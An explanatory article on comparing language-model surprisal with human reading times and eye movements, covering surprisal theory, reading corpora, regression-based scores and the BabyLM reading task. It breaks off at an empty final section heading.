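# Reading times and eye movements as benchmarks for language models

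## What do reading times record, and why compare them with a language model?

Reading time is the time a person spends on each word of a text, typically a few tenths of a second. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, treat it as a sign of mental effort because readers spend longer on words that are long, rare or unexpected. A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next word of a text, so it also provides a measure of how unexpected each word was, given the words before it. Researchers can then calculate how closely this measure tracks reading times.

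Researchers first compared reading times with language models to test theories about readers. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) traces the practice back two decades, to the finding that people read a word faster when it is likely to follow the word before it. The comparison has since become a test of the models as well. If two models give different probabilities to the same text, the one whose probabilities better predict where readers slow down has, on this reasoning, the more human-like expectations. The score is how much a model's probabilities improve a statistical regression that already accounts for properties such as each word's length and frequency. For years, models that were better at predicting text also scored better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen) describes how that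 relationship reversed in studies from around 2022 onward.

### Two ways of timing a reader

Self-paced reading requires only a screen and a key. The text starts out hidden, each key press reveals the next word, and the computer records the time between presses. In the usual version, each press also hides the previous word, so the reader cannot skip ahead or look back. This yields one duration per word per reader, a measure that is easy to collect and analyse but coarse. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, object that the method is unnatural and merges several stages of processing into one number. A slow press might mean that the reader had trouble recognising the word or fitting it into the sentence.

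In eye-tracking studies, a whole sentence or paragraph stays on the screen while a device records where the reader looks, often a thousand times a second. Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Eye-tracking-while-reading*, a survey of the available data, how these recordings become reading times for each word. An algorithm groups the recorded positions into fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot and the reader takes in text, and saccades, the rapid jumps between fixations, when the reader sees very little. The analyst then matches each fixation to a word and adds up the durations. These times depend partly on the algorithm's settings, since a minimum fixation of 50 milliseconds (ms) will produce different fixations from a minimum of 150 ms.

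There are several ways to add up the durations. For example, someone reading the sentence *The baker sold the stale bread* might make seven fixations, in this order: *baker* (210 ms), *sold* (200 ms), *stale* (220 ms), *stale* again (130 ms), back to *sold* (180 ms), *stale* (150 ms), *bread* (240 ms).

The reader never fixates *The* or *the*. Such skipping is normal, especially for short words. The jump from *stale* back to *sold* is a regression, which in eye-movement research means a saccade against the direction of reading. It is unrelated to the statistical regression that produces the score. The standard measures for *sold* and *stale* are as follows.

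| Measure | What it adds up | *sold* | *stale* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | The first fixation on the word | 200 ms | 220 ms |
| First-pass duration (also called gaze duration) | Fixations on the word from first landing on it until the eyes first leave it | 200 ms | 350 ms |
| Go-past duration | All fixations, on this word or earlier ones, from first landing on it until the eyes move beyond it to the right | 200 ms | 680 ms |
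| Total duration | All fixations on the word, whenever they happen | 380 ms | 500 ms |

Go-past duration adds the 180 ms of rereading to the time for *stale*, the word that made the reader go back, while total duration adds it to the time for *sold*, the word the reader went back to.

Real averages are closer together than these invented ones. In *Presenting GECO*, Cop, Dirix and colleagues (2016) recorded people reading an entire novel. Their English monolingual readers averaged 214 ms for first fixation, 232 ms for first-pass, 264 ms for total and 298 ms for go-past duration. Readers skipped about a third of the words. The first-fixation and first-pass averages differ by only 18 ms because readers who fixate a word on the first pass usually do so only once.

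First-pass duration is the most common choice for comparing reading times with a language model. A model's probability for a word depends only on the words before it, whereas total duration includes later visits, when the reader may already have seen what follows. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) focuses on first-pass duration for this reason, and *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) makes the same choice. Go-past duration also stops before the reader moves on to later words, but it includes rereading. Timkey and colleagues associate regressions with trouble integrating a word into its context, and first-pass time with the word's frequency and predictability. This distinction matters most in garden-path sentences, whose opening suggests a structure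 that a later word rules out.

In every measure, a word's difficulty often shows up partly in the time spent on the words after it, which researchers call spillover. If *stale* surprised our reader, some of the extra reading time may appear on *bread*. Wilcox and colleagues note that spillover is larger in self-paced reading than in eye-tracking. Analysts usually account for it by including the previous word's properties in the regression along with the current word's.

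### What a language model supplies

Given the text so far, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is made up of several.

Oh and Linzen use the unfinished sentence *I purchased a …* and ask how much more predictable *banana* is than *cassowary*, a large flightless bird. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has *banana* as one token with a probability of 1/256, but splits *cassowary* into the three tokens *cass*, *ow* and *ary*. It gives *cass* a probability of 1/16,384 after *I purchased a*, then *ow* 1/8 after *cass*, and then *ary* 1/2 after *ow*. Multiplying the three gives 1/262,144 for the whole word.

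Fractions like these are awkward to work with, so researchers convert them to surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit of surprisal is the bit. A word that was certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, a word with a probability of one half has 1 bit, and each further halving adds one more. *Banana*, with a probability of 1/256, has 8 bits, since 256 is 2⁸. For *cassowary*, multiplying the token probabilities becomes adding their surprisals, which gives 14 + 3 + 1 = 18 bits. The ten-bit difference means that the model assigns *banana* 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the probability of *cassowary*.

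Average surprisal over all the tokens of a text measures how well a model predicts that text. It is usually reported as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, and lower values mean better prediction. A model that averages 5 bits per token has a perplexity of 32, the same as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens at every step. Because perplexity is one number for a whole text, two models can have the same perplexity but assign high surprisal to different words, and a comparison with reading times depends on which words those are.

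### Surprisal theory

Surprisal theory is the reason to expect a connection between these bits and reading times. According to the theory, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. John Hale proposed this idea in 2001, and in 2008 Roger Levy gave an argument for why it should be true.

On Levy's account, a reader partway through a sentence considers many possible structures for it at once, some more probable than others. Each structure includes specific words, so every new word is compatible with some structures and rules out the rest. Suppose the structures compatible with the next word have a combined probability of 1/8 before the reader sees it. When the word arrives, the probability of every other structure falls to zero. The probabilities of the remaining structures must then add up to one, so each becomes eight times as probable as it was.

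How large a change of mind is this? The standard measure of the distance from old beliefs to new ones is relative entropy, which takes the logarithm of each structure's new probability divided by its old one and averages these logarithms using the new probabilities:

Σ P_new × log₂(P_new / P_old)

Every survivor has grown by the same factor of eight, so the average is simply log₂ 8, or 3 bits. But 1/8 was also the probability of the word itself, because the word would appear exactly when one of the compatible structures was the right one. Its surprisal is therefore 3 bits too. The surprisal of a word equals the amount of revision it forces on the reader, and if revision is what takes effort, reading time should rise with surprisal. (Whether it rises in a straight line, with each extra bit costing the same number of milliseconds, is disputed.)

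Levy further inferred that whatever readers know about grammar, the topic or the world affects processing time only by changing how probable the next word is. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite this claim under Levy's name for it, the "causal bottleneck". It allows a language model to be compared with readers even if its internal workings don't resemble a brain's. If the model's probabilities match the reader's, its surprisals should predict the reader's times.

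A good deal of evidence supports the theory. Wilcox and colleagues tested eleven languages from five families and found that adding surprisal improved the prediction of reading times in all eleven. This finding is weaker than the bottleneck claim that nothing else about the context should matter once surprisal is known. Timkey and colleagues point out that established models of eye movements, such as E-Z Reader, treat predictability as one influence among several.

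The theory is about the reader's own expectations, which nobody can observe directly, and the language model only estimates them. When a model's surprisals predict reading times badly, its probabilities may differ from the reader's, or reading time may depend on something other than surprisal. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from a single poor score.

### Why not ask people instead?

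For decades, researchers measured people's expectations by asking them rather than estimating them with a model. In the cloze task, which dates from 1953, participants see the beginning of a passage and type the word they think comes next. A word's cloze probability is the share of participants who give it.

In *The Provo Corpus*, Luke and Christianson (2017) collected about 40 cloze answers for every word after the first in each of 55 short passages. One passage opens "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still", and the next word is *blocked*. Only 7 percent of the answers were *blocked*, but participants had a good idea of what was coming, since 79 percent of the answers were verbs and the two most frequent were *closed* and *covered*. A plain cloze score gives no credit for such answers, so Luke and Christianson also scored the answers for word class, inflection and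 meaning.

Rare words are a harder problem because, with 40 answers, the lowest score above zero is 1/40. A word with a true probability of 1/256, like *banana* in the example above, would probably score zero, and so would *cassowary* at 1/262,144, even though it is about a thousand times less likely. A score of zero also gives infinite surprisal, so the analyst has to replace it with some small number.

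Adding more participants would help only slowly. If a million people completed *I purchased a …*, about four would answer *cassowary* and about two would name some animal half as probable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Oh and Linzen estimate that reliably comparing two improbable words would take many millions of participants. Researchers can't avoid the problem by using only predictable words, because Luke and Christianson note that contexts pointing strongly to one next word are relatively rare in connected text.

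Counting words in large collections of text requires no participants. An n-gram model estimates the probability of *banana* after *purchased a* from how often *purchased a banana* occurs relative to *purchased a*. This distinguishes the probabilities of rare words far better than 40 volunteers can, but the model typically uses only the previous one to four words, and its estimates are poor for sequences missing from its collection. Neural language models use much longer contexts and generalise to new ones. Oh and Linzen recount that cognitive scientists quickly adopted them after finding that they explained more of the variation in reading times than n-gram models did.

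### The texts and the readers

Recording eye movements is slow, so most studies reuse a few corpora, each consisting of a text and the reading times of everyone who read it. Six recur throughout this literature. *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest in English. MECO, which covers the most languages, came out in two waves, and *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)* (Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) describes the second.

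| Corpus | Language | Text | Readers | Words in the text | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | English, with a separate French part | Newspaper editorials | 10 English, 10 French | 51,501 (English) | Eye-tracking |
| Natural Stories | English | Short stories and expository articles | 181 | 10,245 | Self-paced reading |
| Provo | English | 55 short passages from news, popular science and fiction | 84 | 2,689 | Eye-tracking |
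| GECO | English and Dutch | An Agatha Christie novel | 14 English monolinguals, 19 Dutch–English bilinguals | 54,364 (English), 59,716 (Dutch) | Eye-tracking |
| MECO | 21 languages | 12 encyclopedia-style texts per language | 580 in Wave 1, 654 in Wave 2 | Roughly 1,500 to 3,000 per language | Eye-tracking |
| OneStop | English | 30 *Guardian* articles, original and simplified | 360 | 19,428 (original), 15,737 (simplified) | Eye-tracking |

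The corpora differ in how they balance the number of readers against the amount of text. Dundee and GECO each have over 50,000 words of English, but only 10 and 14 people, respectively, read the whole text, so one unusual reader can noticeably affect the results. Provo has 84 readers but only about ten pages of text. Richard Futrell and colleagues deliberately included rare grammatical constructions in Natural Stories. The typical reader is a university student. Almost all the readers in Provo, GECO and MECO were recruited on campuses, and 264 of the 360 people in OneStop were students.

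Published descriptions do not always agree on the numbers, and those of Provo are the most likely to mislead. Luke and Christianson kept cloze answers from 470 people who took an online survey. The reading times come from 84 other people, whose eyes a tracker recorded as they read the passages. Later papers sometimes confuse the two groups. Michaelov and Levy, for instance, describe Provo as eye-tracking data from 470 participants.

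The other discrepancies are smaller. For the English part of Dundee, Luke and Christianson give 56,212 tokens, while Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, count 51,501 words. Surveys that list 20 readers for Dundee include the French group. Studies of English models tend to use only GECO's 14 monolinguals, because the bilinguals read half the novel in each language. For the first wave of MECO, Siegelman and colleagues report 580 readers and Jakobi and colleagues 535. Some descriptions also make MECO's texts sound more uniform across languages than they are. According to *Quantifying word informativeness and its impact on eye-movement reading behavior*, five of the twelve texts are translations of the same English originals, and the research teams wrote the other seven separately on similar topics.

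OneStop needs the most care because it combines several experiments. Each person read ten of the thirty articles, with some paragraphs in the original wording and others simplified, and then reread two of the ten. Half of the participants saw a comprehension question before each paragraph, so they could read to find the answer. Only the first readings by the remaining 180 participants show ordinary reading of an unfamiliar text, which is what the other five corpora record.

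## How is the gain over a baseline computed?

To measure what a language model's surprisals add to a baseline, researchers fit two regressions to the same reading times, one with only baseline predictors such as word length and frequency and one that also includes surprisal, and compare how well they fit. The baseline is needed because long and rare words take longer to read and also tend to have high surprisal, so even a model that ignored context and used only word frequencies would produce surprisals that correlate with reading times.

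Stefan Frank and Rens Bod used this comparison in 2011 to rank language models on the Dundee corpus, and called the result psychological accuracy. In *Sequential vs. Hierarchical Syntactic Models of Human Incremental Sentence Processing* (2012), Fossum and Levy repeated the analysis with better estimates of word and word-pair frequencies in the baseline, and the differences Frank and Bod had found between grammar-based and purely sequential models disappeared. In *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function* (2018), Goodkind and Bicknell compared seven models, from bigrams to neural networks, and reported the score as a gain in log-likelihood, which is still the usual form. Many later papers call this gain psychometric predictive power.

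### From tokens to words

The analyst first adds up the surprisals of each word's tokens, as with *cassowary* earlier, taking care to match tokens to words. For example, the Dundee corpus treats *Bill's* as one word, but Goodkind and Bicknell's models split it into *Bill* and *'s*, so the researchers had to add the two log probabilities together. Many models also attach the space before a word to the word's first token. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference during Sentence Comprehension*, Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026) move the probability of that space to the preceding word. Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024) consider this correction optional in *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*.

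The analyst then discards words whose reading times are missing or hard to interpret. Kajikawa and colleagues drop skipped words, the first and last words of each sentence, and any word containing punctuation. In self-paced data they also drop times under 100 ms or over 3,000 ms, which probably reflect a hasty key press or a distraction. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) excludes the first word of each sentence partly because some of the models it tests had extra training to follow instructions, and such models tend to assign high probability to stock phrases like "Sure, here is my answer" at the start of a sentence.

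The regression for each word also uses the properties of earlier words, so one unusable word can rule out the next. Goodkind and Bicknell excluded words before punctuation, words containing anything but letters, words at either end of a line and words missing from their models' vocabulary. They also excluded most words that followed a problem word. This left 289,726 of about 436,000 first-pass durations. Some studies discard skipped words, but Wilcox and colleagues kept them in their eleven-language study, with a reading time of zero. Whatever the rules, both regressions must use exactly the same words, or a difference in fit could come from a difference in data.

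### The two regressions

Kajikawa and colleagues give a typical specification, from a study of how the amount of context available to the language model GPT-2 affects its fit. They average each word's reading time (RT) over readers. Their baseline regression is:

RTₜ = β₀ + β₁·positionₜ + β₂·lengthₜ + β₃·lengthₜ₋₁ + β₄·lengthₜ₋₂ + β₅·unigramₜ + β₆·unigramₜ₋₁ + β₇·unigramₜ₋₂ + εₜ

Here *t* numbers the words, so *t*−1 is the previous word and *t*−2 the one before that. Position is the word's place in the document, and length is its number of characters. *Unigram* is unigram surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's frequency regardless of context, which Kajikawa and colleagues estimated from about 33 billion tokens of text. The fitting procedure sets the coefficients, β₀ to β₇. The last term, εₜ, is the error, the part of the reading time that the predictors don't account for. Kajikawa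 and colleagues assume the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a variance of σ².

The full regression adds the language model's surprisal for the same three words:

RTₜ = γ₀ + γ₁·positionₜ + γ₂·lengthₜ + γ₃·lengthₜ₋₁ + γ₄·lengthₜ₋₂ + γ₅·unigramₜ + γ₆·unigramₜ₋₁ + γ₇·unigramₜ₋₂ + γ₈·surprisalₜ + γ₉·surprisalₜ₋₁ + γ₁₀·surprisalₜ₋₂ + εₜ

The coefficients have new letters because the procedure estimates all of them again. Rare words tend to be surprising, so the model with surprisal may attribute to surprisal part of the slowdown that the baseline attributes to rarity.

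The earlier words are included because of spillover. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) reports significant spillover from the surprisal of the three previous words in self-paced reading, the two previous words in Dundee, and only the one previous word in Provo.

Papers differ in which surprisal terms they count toward a language model's score. Kajikawa and colleagues' score measures the joint contribution of all three surprisal terms. Kuribayashi and colleagues describe a baseline that leaves out only the current word's surprisal, so their score measures the contribution of that term alone. The two scores would differ even for the same language model and the same reading times.

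### Three measures of the same improvement

Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible in total. This total is the residual sum of squares (RSS). The total sum of squares (TSS) is what the same calculation gives if the prediction for every word is simply the average reading time. R-squared is the share of variance that a regression explains:

R² = 1 − RSS / TSS

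Delta R-squared is the difference between the two regressions:

delta R² = R²_full − R²_base

Partial R-squared compares the improvement with what the baseline left unexplained, instead of with all the variance:

partial R² = (RSS_base − RSS_full) / RSS_base

By the definition of R², RSS_base equals (1 − R²_base) × TSS, and the drop from RSS_base to RSS_full equals delta R² × TSS. Dividing one by the other gives

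partial R² = delta R² / (1 − R²_base)

Delta log-likelihood starts from a different idea. A regression with normal errors gives each word a whole bell curve of possible reading times, centred on the predicted time. The height of the curve at the time that readers actually took is the probability density of that observation, and its logarithm is

ln p(RTₜ) = −½ ln(2πσ²) − (RTₜ − predictedₜ)² / (2σ²)

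A good prediction puts the centre of the curve close to the observed time. Delta log-likelihood is the average gain in this logarithm over the N observations:

delta log-likelihood = (1/N) × Σ [ln p_full(RTₜ) − ln p_base(RTₜ)]

Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Log-likelihood comes from the regression's probability density for a reading time, whereas surprisal comes from the language model's probability for a word.

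The log-likelihood gain looks unrelated to R-squared, but on the data used for fitting, one follows from the other. The best estimate of σ² is then RSS/N, the average squared error. The last term of the log density therefore averages exactly one half in both regressions and cancels out of the difference. Only the terms with σ² remain, and they give

delta log-likelihood = −½ ln(RSS_full / RSS_base) = −½ ln(1 − partial R²)

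For small improvements, the gain is very close to half of partial R-squared. A gain of 0.01 nats means that surprisal explained about 2 percent of the variance the baseline left unexplained. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) used this link to train language models to fit reading times better. It reduced the regression's squared error, which is equivalent to raising delta log-likelihood when errors are normally distributed.

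Reading times have a long tail of slow responses. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) allows for this by using a log-normal distribution instead of assuming normal errors. The same formulas then apply to the variance of log reading time, so a gain of 0.01 nats no longer refers to variance in milliseconds.

### A worked example

Suppose the average reading times of the words in a text have a standard deviation of 50 ms, and so a variance of 2,500 ms². The baseline regression leaves 1,750 ms² unexplained, which makes its R-squared 0.30. Adding surprisal reduces the unexplained variance to 1,700 ms², for an R-squared of 0.32.

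Delta R-squared is 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02. Partial R-squared is 0.02 / 0.70, or about 0.029, because surprisal removed 50 ms² of the 1,750 ms² of variance that the baseline left unexplained. Delta log-likelihood is −½ ln(1 − 0.0286), or about 0.0145 nats. The typical prediction error falls from 41.8 ms to 41.2 ms.

With a different baseline, the same delta R-squared corresponds to different values of the other two measures.

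| Baseline R² | Full R² | Delta R² | Partial R² | Delta log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.0112 nats |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.0145 nats |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.0256 nats |

If two language models are compared on the same words, reading times and baseline, their order is the same on all three measures, since the measures rise and fall together. Comparisons between studies are harder, because a delta R-squared of 0.02 on one corpus may correspond to more than twice the log-likelihood gain of the same delta R-squared on another.

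The score of 0.0145 nats is an average over thousands of words, and the gain also varies a lot between them. Say readers took 300 ms on one word, for which the baseline predicted 250 ms and the full regression 258 ms. The gain for that word is about 0.21 nats, fourteen times the average. For another word, which took 230 ms, the baseline predicted 240 ms and the full regression 250 ms. Adding surprisal made this prediction worse, so the gain is about −0.07 nats.

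Some papers add up the gains instead of averaging them. Goodkind and Bicknell's best model scored 284 and their worst 151, summed over 289,726 durations. That is about 0.0010 and 0.0005 nats per duration, far below the invented example. One reason is that they predicted each reader's individual times, which are much noisier than averages across readers. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues switched to the average per word in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension Behavior* (2020), because a total grows with the size of the corpus and their three corpora had very different sizes. Totals still appear in recent work, including *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

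### Testing the regression on new words

Adding a predictor to a regression cannot lower R-squared on the data used for fitting. A coefficient of zero for the new predictor reproduces the old predictions exactly, so fitting produces a different coefficient only if it reduces the squared error. Some other value nearly always does, even if the new predictor is a column of random numbers, because random numbers will match some of the chance variation in any set of reading times. Nearly every language model would therefore get a score above zero, however bad its probabilities.

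According to statistical theory, predictors with no real connection to reading times still raise the total log-likelihood by about half a nat each on average, if the observations are independent. Goodkind and Bicknell added two surprisal terms and calculated their scores on the data used for fitting, so chance would account for about 1 nat of their totals of 151 to 284. With so many observations and so few new terms, this was unlikely to affect their results much.

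The danger is greater with a small text and a flexible regression. Many researchers let reading time follow a curve instead of a straight line as surprisal increases, and each curve has many adjustable parameters. In a text of 2,700 words, about the length of Provo, with one average time per word, twenty useless parameters would produce a spurious gain of about 10 nats in total, or 0.0037 per word. That is a quarter of the gain in the worked example. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) limits its curves to six basis functions, the simple shapes that combine into a curve, to reduce this danger.

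A more general remedy is to score the regressions on data that was not used to fit them. The 2020 paper by Wilcox and colleagues introduced this change along with the per-word average, and Kajikawa and colleagues do the same. The usual procedure is tenfold cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into ten parts, fits both regressions on nine of them, and calculates the gain in log-likelihood on the tenth. Each part serves as the test set once, so every word contributes to the score once, using coefficients fitted without it. Bu and colleagues instead split each corpus once, fitting the regressions on half, reporting scores on a quarter, and keeping the last quarter for statistical tests.

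These precautions apply to the regression, not the language model. Most studies don't train the language model on reading times, so only the regression's coefficients and its estimate of σ² can overfit.

Useless predictors worsen the fit to new data by about as much as they seemed to improve it during fitting, so a score can be negative. In the eleven-language study, Wilcox and colleagues interpret a negative value, like a zero, as a sign that the added predictors do not help. On new data, the formula linking delta log-likelihood to partial R-squared holds only approximately, because the average squared error will differ somewhat from the σ² estimated during fitting. The formula is still a reasonable way to convert one score into the other when the gain is small and the corpus is large.

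### Allowing for differences between readers

The regressions above predict times averaged across readers, which removes the differences between readers. Averaging also removes much of the noise, which raises R-squared and makes scores hard to compare with those from individual times. The alternative is to keep one observation for each reader and word. But if one reader typically spends 200 ms on a word and another 300 ms, an ordinary regression counts the difference as error. It also treats thousands of observations from the same ten people as if they came from thousands of unrelated people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

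Mixed-effects regression deals with this by giving each reader, *r*, a personal adjustment:

RTₜᵣ = (β₀ + uᵣ) + (β₁ + vᵣ)·surprisalₜ + … + εₜᵣ

The adjustment uᵣ, called a random intercept, raises or lowers the predicted reading times for a reader overall. The random slope vᵣ adjusts how strongly surprisal affects them. The procedure treats these adjustments as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates its spread, which pulls the estimates for readers with little data towards the average. Words and sentences can have random intercepts too. If one word is slow for everybody, for reasons that no predictor covers, its intercept can absorb the effect.

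Researchers disagree about whether surprisal should have random slopes. Fossum and Levy, following Frank and Bod, gave each reader a random intercept and a random slope for word length but none for surprisal, because readers might vary more in their response to one model's surprisals than to another's, which would make comparisons between models unreliable. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) uses the same reader effects. Bu and colleagues give every reader a slope for every predictor, and add the slopes for surprisal only in the full regression. Their score therefore includes the gain from modeling how readers differ in their response to surprisal, as well as the gain from the average effect.

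Mixed-effects studies generally report log-likelihood, partly because R-squared has no single definition when there is variance between readers, between words and within both. The software that Goodkind and Bicknell used fits mixed models with restricted maximum likelihood by default. Log-likelihoods from that method cannot be compared between regressions with different predictors, so they switched to ordinary maximum likelihood, which Bu and colleagues and the study of Chinese also use.

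These tools can't be used on averaged data. Kajikawa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their design, which they chose in order to isolate differences between words and keep the computation manageable.

### What the number does not measure

A delta R-squared of 0.02 means that adding predictors based on the language model's word probabilities to the baseline explains a further 2 percent of the variance in reading times. It does not measure how often the model's best guess was the word that came next. A model whose first guess was always wrong could still score well if it gave especially low probabilities to the words on which readers slowed down. The 0.02 should be compared with a maximum below 1, since part of the variance in reading times is noise that no model could explain.

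The score, a gain in log-likelihood, is also different from the size of the slowdown. With both Goodkind and Bicknell's best model and their worst, a bigram model, reading time on the current word rose by 3.04 ms for each tenfold drop in the word's probability, or about 0.9 ms per bit. The coefficient for the previous word's surprisal was about 15 percent larger with the best model than with the bigram model, but the gain in log-likelihood was 88 percent larger.

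The algebra for a single added predictor shows how this can happen:

partial R² = slope² × V_new / V_left

Here V_new is the variance in surprisal that the baseline predictors don't explain, and V_left is the variance in reading time that they don't explain. Two models with the same slope will get different scores if one model's surprisal has more variance that word length and frequency don't explain. Two models with different slopes can also get the same score. In the worked example, surprisal removed 50 ms² of variance, which gave a score of 0.02. A model would get that score with a slope of about 3.5 ms per bit if the part of its surprisal not explained by the baseline has a standard deviation of 2 bits, or with a slope of about 1.8 ms per bit if the standard deviation is 4 bits.

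The fit of a linear regression doesn't depend on whether a model's surprisals are too high or too low overall. If all the surprisals doubled, their coefficients would halve and the predictions would stay the same. The score depends on the pattern of surprisal across words, so a model can be badly overconfident without scoring lower.

The score doesn't depend on the direction of the effect. If readers consistently sped up on words with high surprisal, the regression would give surprisal a negative coefficient and the score would be just as high, even though the result would contradict surprisal theory. Researchers therefore have to check the sign separately. Kuribayashi and colleagues did so and found that the coefficients were significantly above zero for all 26 of their models.

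## Which benchmarks use these scores, and when is a gap between two models real?

In research papers, each team chooses its own corpus, baseline and set of models. Two public benchmarks fix these choices so that anyone can compare models on equal terms. The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest to train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters while learning a language. Brain-Score Language ranks models by how closely they match human brain recordings and behaviour. A third benchmark, *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025), has the opposite aim. It evaluates models that take eye movements as input and infer something about the reader or the text.

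### BabyLM's reading task

The third BabyLM Challenge, held in 2025, limited entrants to 100 million words of training text in its main track, Strict, and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. A model could go through that text about ten times. Two further tracks allowed images or feedback from a larger "teacher" model. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that leading language models train on orders of magnitude more words than a person hears in a lifetime, which is one reason many people dismiss them as irrelevant to the study of the human mind.

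Earlier rounds tested grammar, world knowledge and standard language-processing tasks. The 2025 round added a "human-likeness" score with its own prize. The new tasks included predicting reading times, inflecting made-up words as people do, and learning words in the order that children learn them. To calculate the score for the last task, called the age-of-acquisition score, the organisers track each word's surprisal through training, estimate when the model acquired the word, and correlate these estimates with the ages at which children acquire the same words.

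The reading task uses 205 separate English sentences of 5 to 15 words each, 1,726 words in all, so a model can't score better by using earlier paragraphs of a text. Stefan Frank and colleagues first recorded self-paced reading times and eye movements for these sentences. De Varda, Marelli and Amenta (2023) then added cloze answers, ratings of how expected each word was, and surprisals from several language models in *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences*.

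Charpentier and colleagues describe the task as a correlation between surprisal and reading time, but the scores they plot lie between 0 and about 0.08. If 0.08 were a correlation, surprisal would account for only 0.6 percent (0.08²) of the variance in reading times. The model cards for BabyLM's own baseline models define the score differently. In Charpentier's *Model Card for GPT-BERT Mixed*, it is the change in R-squared from a baseline regression, with no spillover for eye-tracking and one word of spillover for self-paced reading. By that definition, a score of 0.08 means that surprisal explains a further 8 percent of the variance.

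The cards report this change in percentage points. GPT-BERT, the baseline in the table's first four rows, is trained both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones, so each version has one score for each way of using it. A second card, *Model Card for GPT-BERT Masked Focus*, covers a larger version trained on ten times as much text. The last row comes from BabyLM's *Model Card for the Preference Optimization Interaction Baseline*, where the results are marked as awaiting an update.

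| Baseline model | Training text | Eye-tracking | Self-paced reading | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT Mixed, next-token | 10 million words | 9.50 | 3.37 | 6.44 |
| GPT-BERT Mixed, masked | 10 million words | 9.78 | 3.33 | 6.56 |
| GPT-BERT Masked Focus, next-token | 100 million words | 8.80 | 3.30 | 6.05 |
| GPT-BERT Masked Focus, masked | 100 million words | 9.34 | 3.34 | 6.34 |
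| Preference optimization, next-token | At most 100 million words | 7.89 | 3.18 | 5.54 |

Written as fractions, the means are 0.055 to 0.066, which fits the range that Charpentier and colleagues plot, so the plotted score is probably the average of the two. The cards do not list the predictors in the baseline regression. They also give one figure for eye-tracking, although the data include four eye-movement measures, among them first-pass and go-past duration. Without these details, readers can't compare a BabyLM score of 0.06 with a delta R-squared from another study.

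Whether the analysis includes spillover also affects which predictors score well. De Varda and colleagues found that language models explained eye-tracking data particularly well when the analysis ignored spillover. When it included spillover, human ratings of how expected each word was did better, both for eye movements and for self-paced reading. The organisers followed the advice of the papers behind each task, and for eye-tracking this meant a setting that favours language models.

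### How much reading counts toward human-likeness

Among the best entries and baselines that Charpentier and colleagues list, human-likeness totals range from −9.3 to 31.5. BitMar, the only entry trained on images as well as text, scored lowest. (Totals can be negative because some tasks are scored as correlations.) MoEP, which splits processing among several specialised modules and won the Strict-Small prize, scored highest. Charpentier and colleagues say it had particularly high age-of-acquisition scores but do not mention its reading score. In the Strict track, the winning entry scored 20.4, while one of the organisers' GPT-BERT baselines scored 26.5.

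Reading could have had only a small influence on these totals. Suppose the total is a plain average of four tasks: reading, two tests with made-up words, and age of acquisition. A model that gains 2 points of delta R-squared in reading, a large improvement by the standards of the table above, then raises its total by half a point. A gain of 8 points, the full plotted range, would raise the total by 2, while the totals span almost 41 points. MoEP finished 4.8 points ahead of the next model listed in its track. To close that gap through reading alone, the other model would have had to gain 19 points, more than twice the highest reading score in the plots.

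Scores on the tests with made-up words vary far more than reading scores. In one, a model turns an invented adjective such as *cormasive* into a noun, either *cormasivity* or *cormasiveness*. GPT-BERT Mixed scored 45 on this test as a next-token predictor and 16 as a masked model. That 29-point difference would change a four-task average by about 7 points. The corresponding difference in reading was 0.12 points, which would change the average by 0.03.

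In an average like this, the task with the widest spread of scores has the most influence, whatever its nominal weight. Organisers could avoid this by putting every task on a common scale, for instance by dividing each score by the task's standard deviation across entries. But this would also magnify chance differences in reading scores, so organisers would first need to know how large those differences are.

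Reading scores also showed no strong relationship with the number of words a model had trained on. Charpentier and colleagues found that grammar scores rose steadily during training, while reading scores did not. The baselines fit this pattern, since the GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words scored slightly lower on reading than the one trained on 10 million. By itself, this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training data, because the two versions also differ in size and in how much of their training consisted of filling in hidden tokens.

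### The 2026 round

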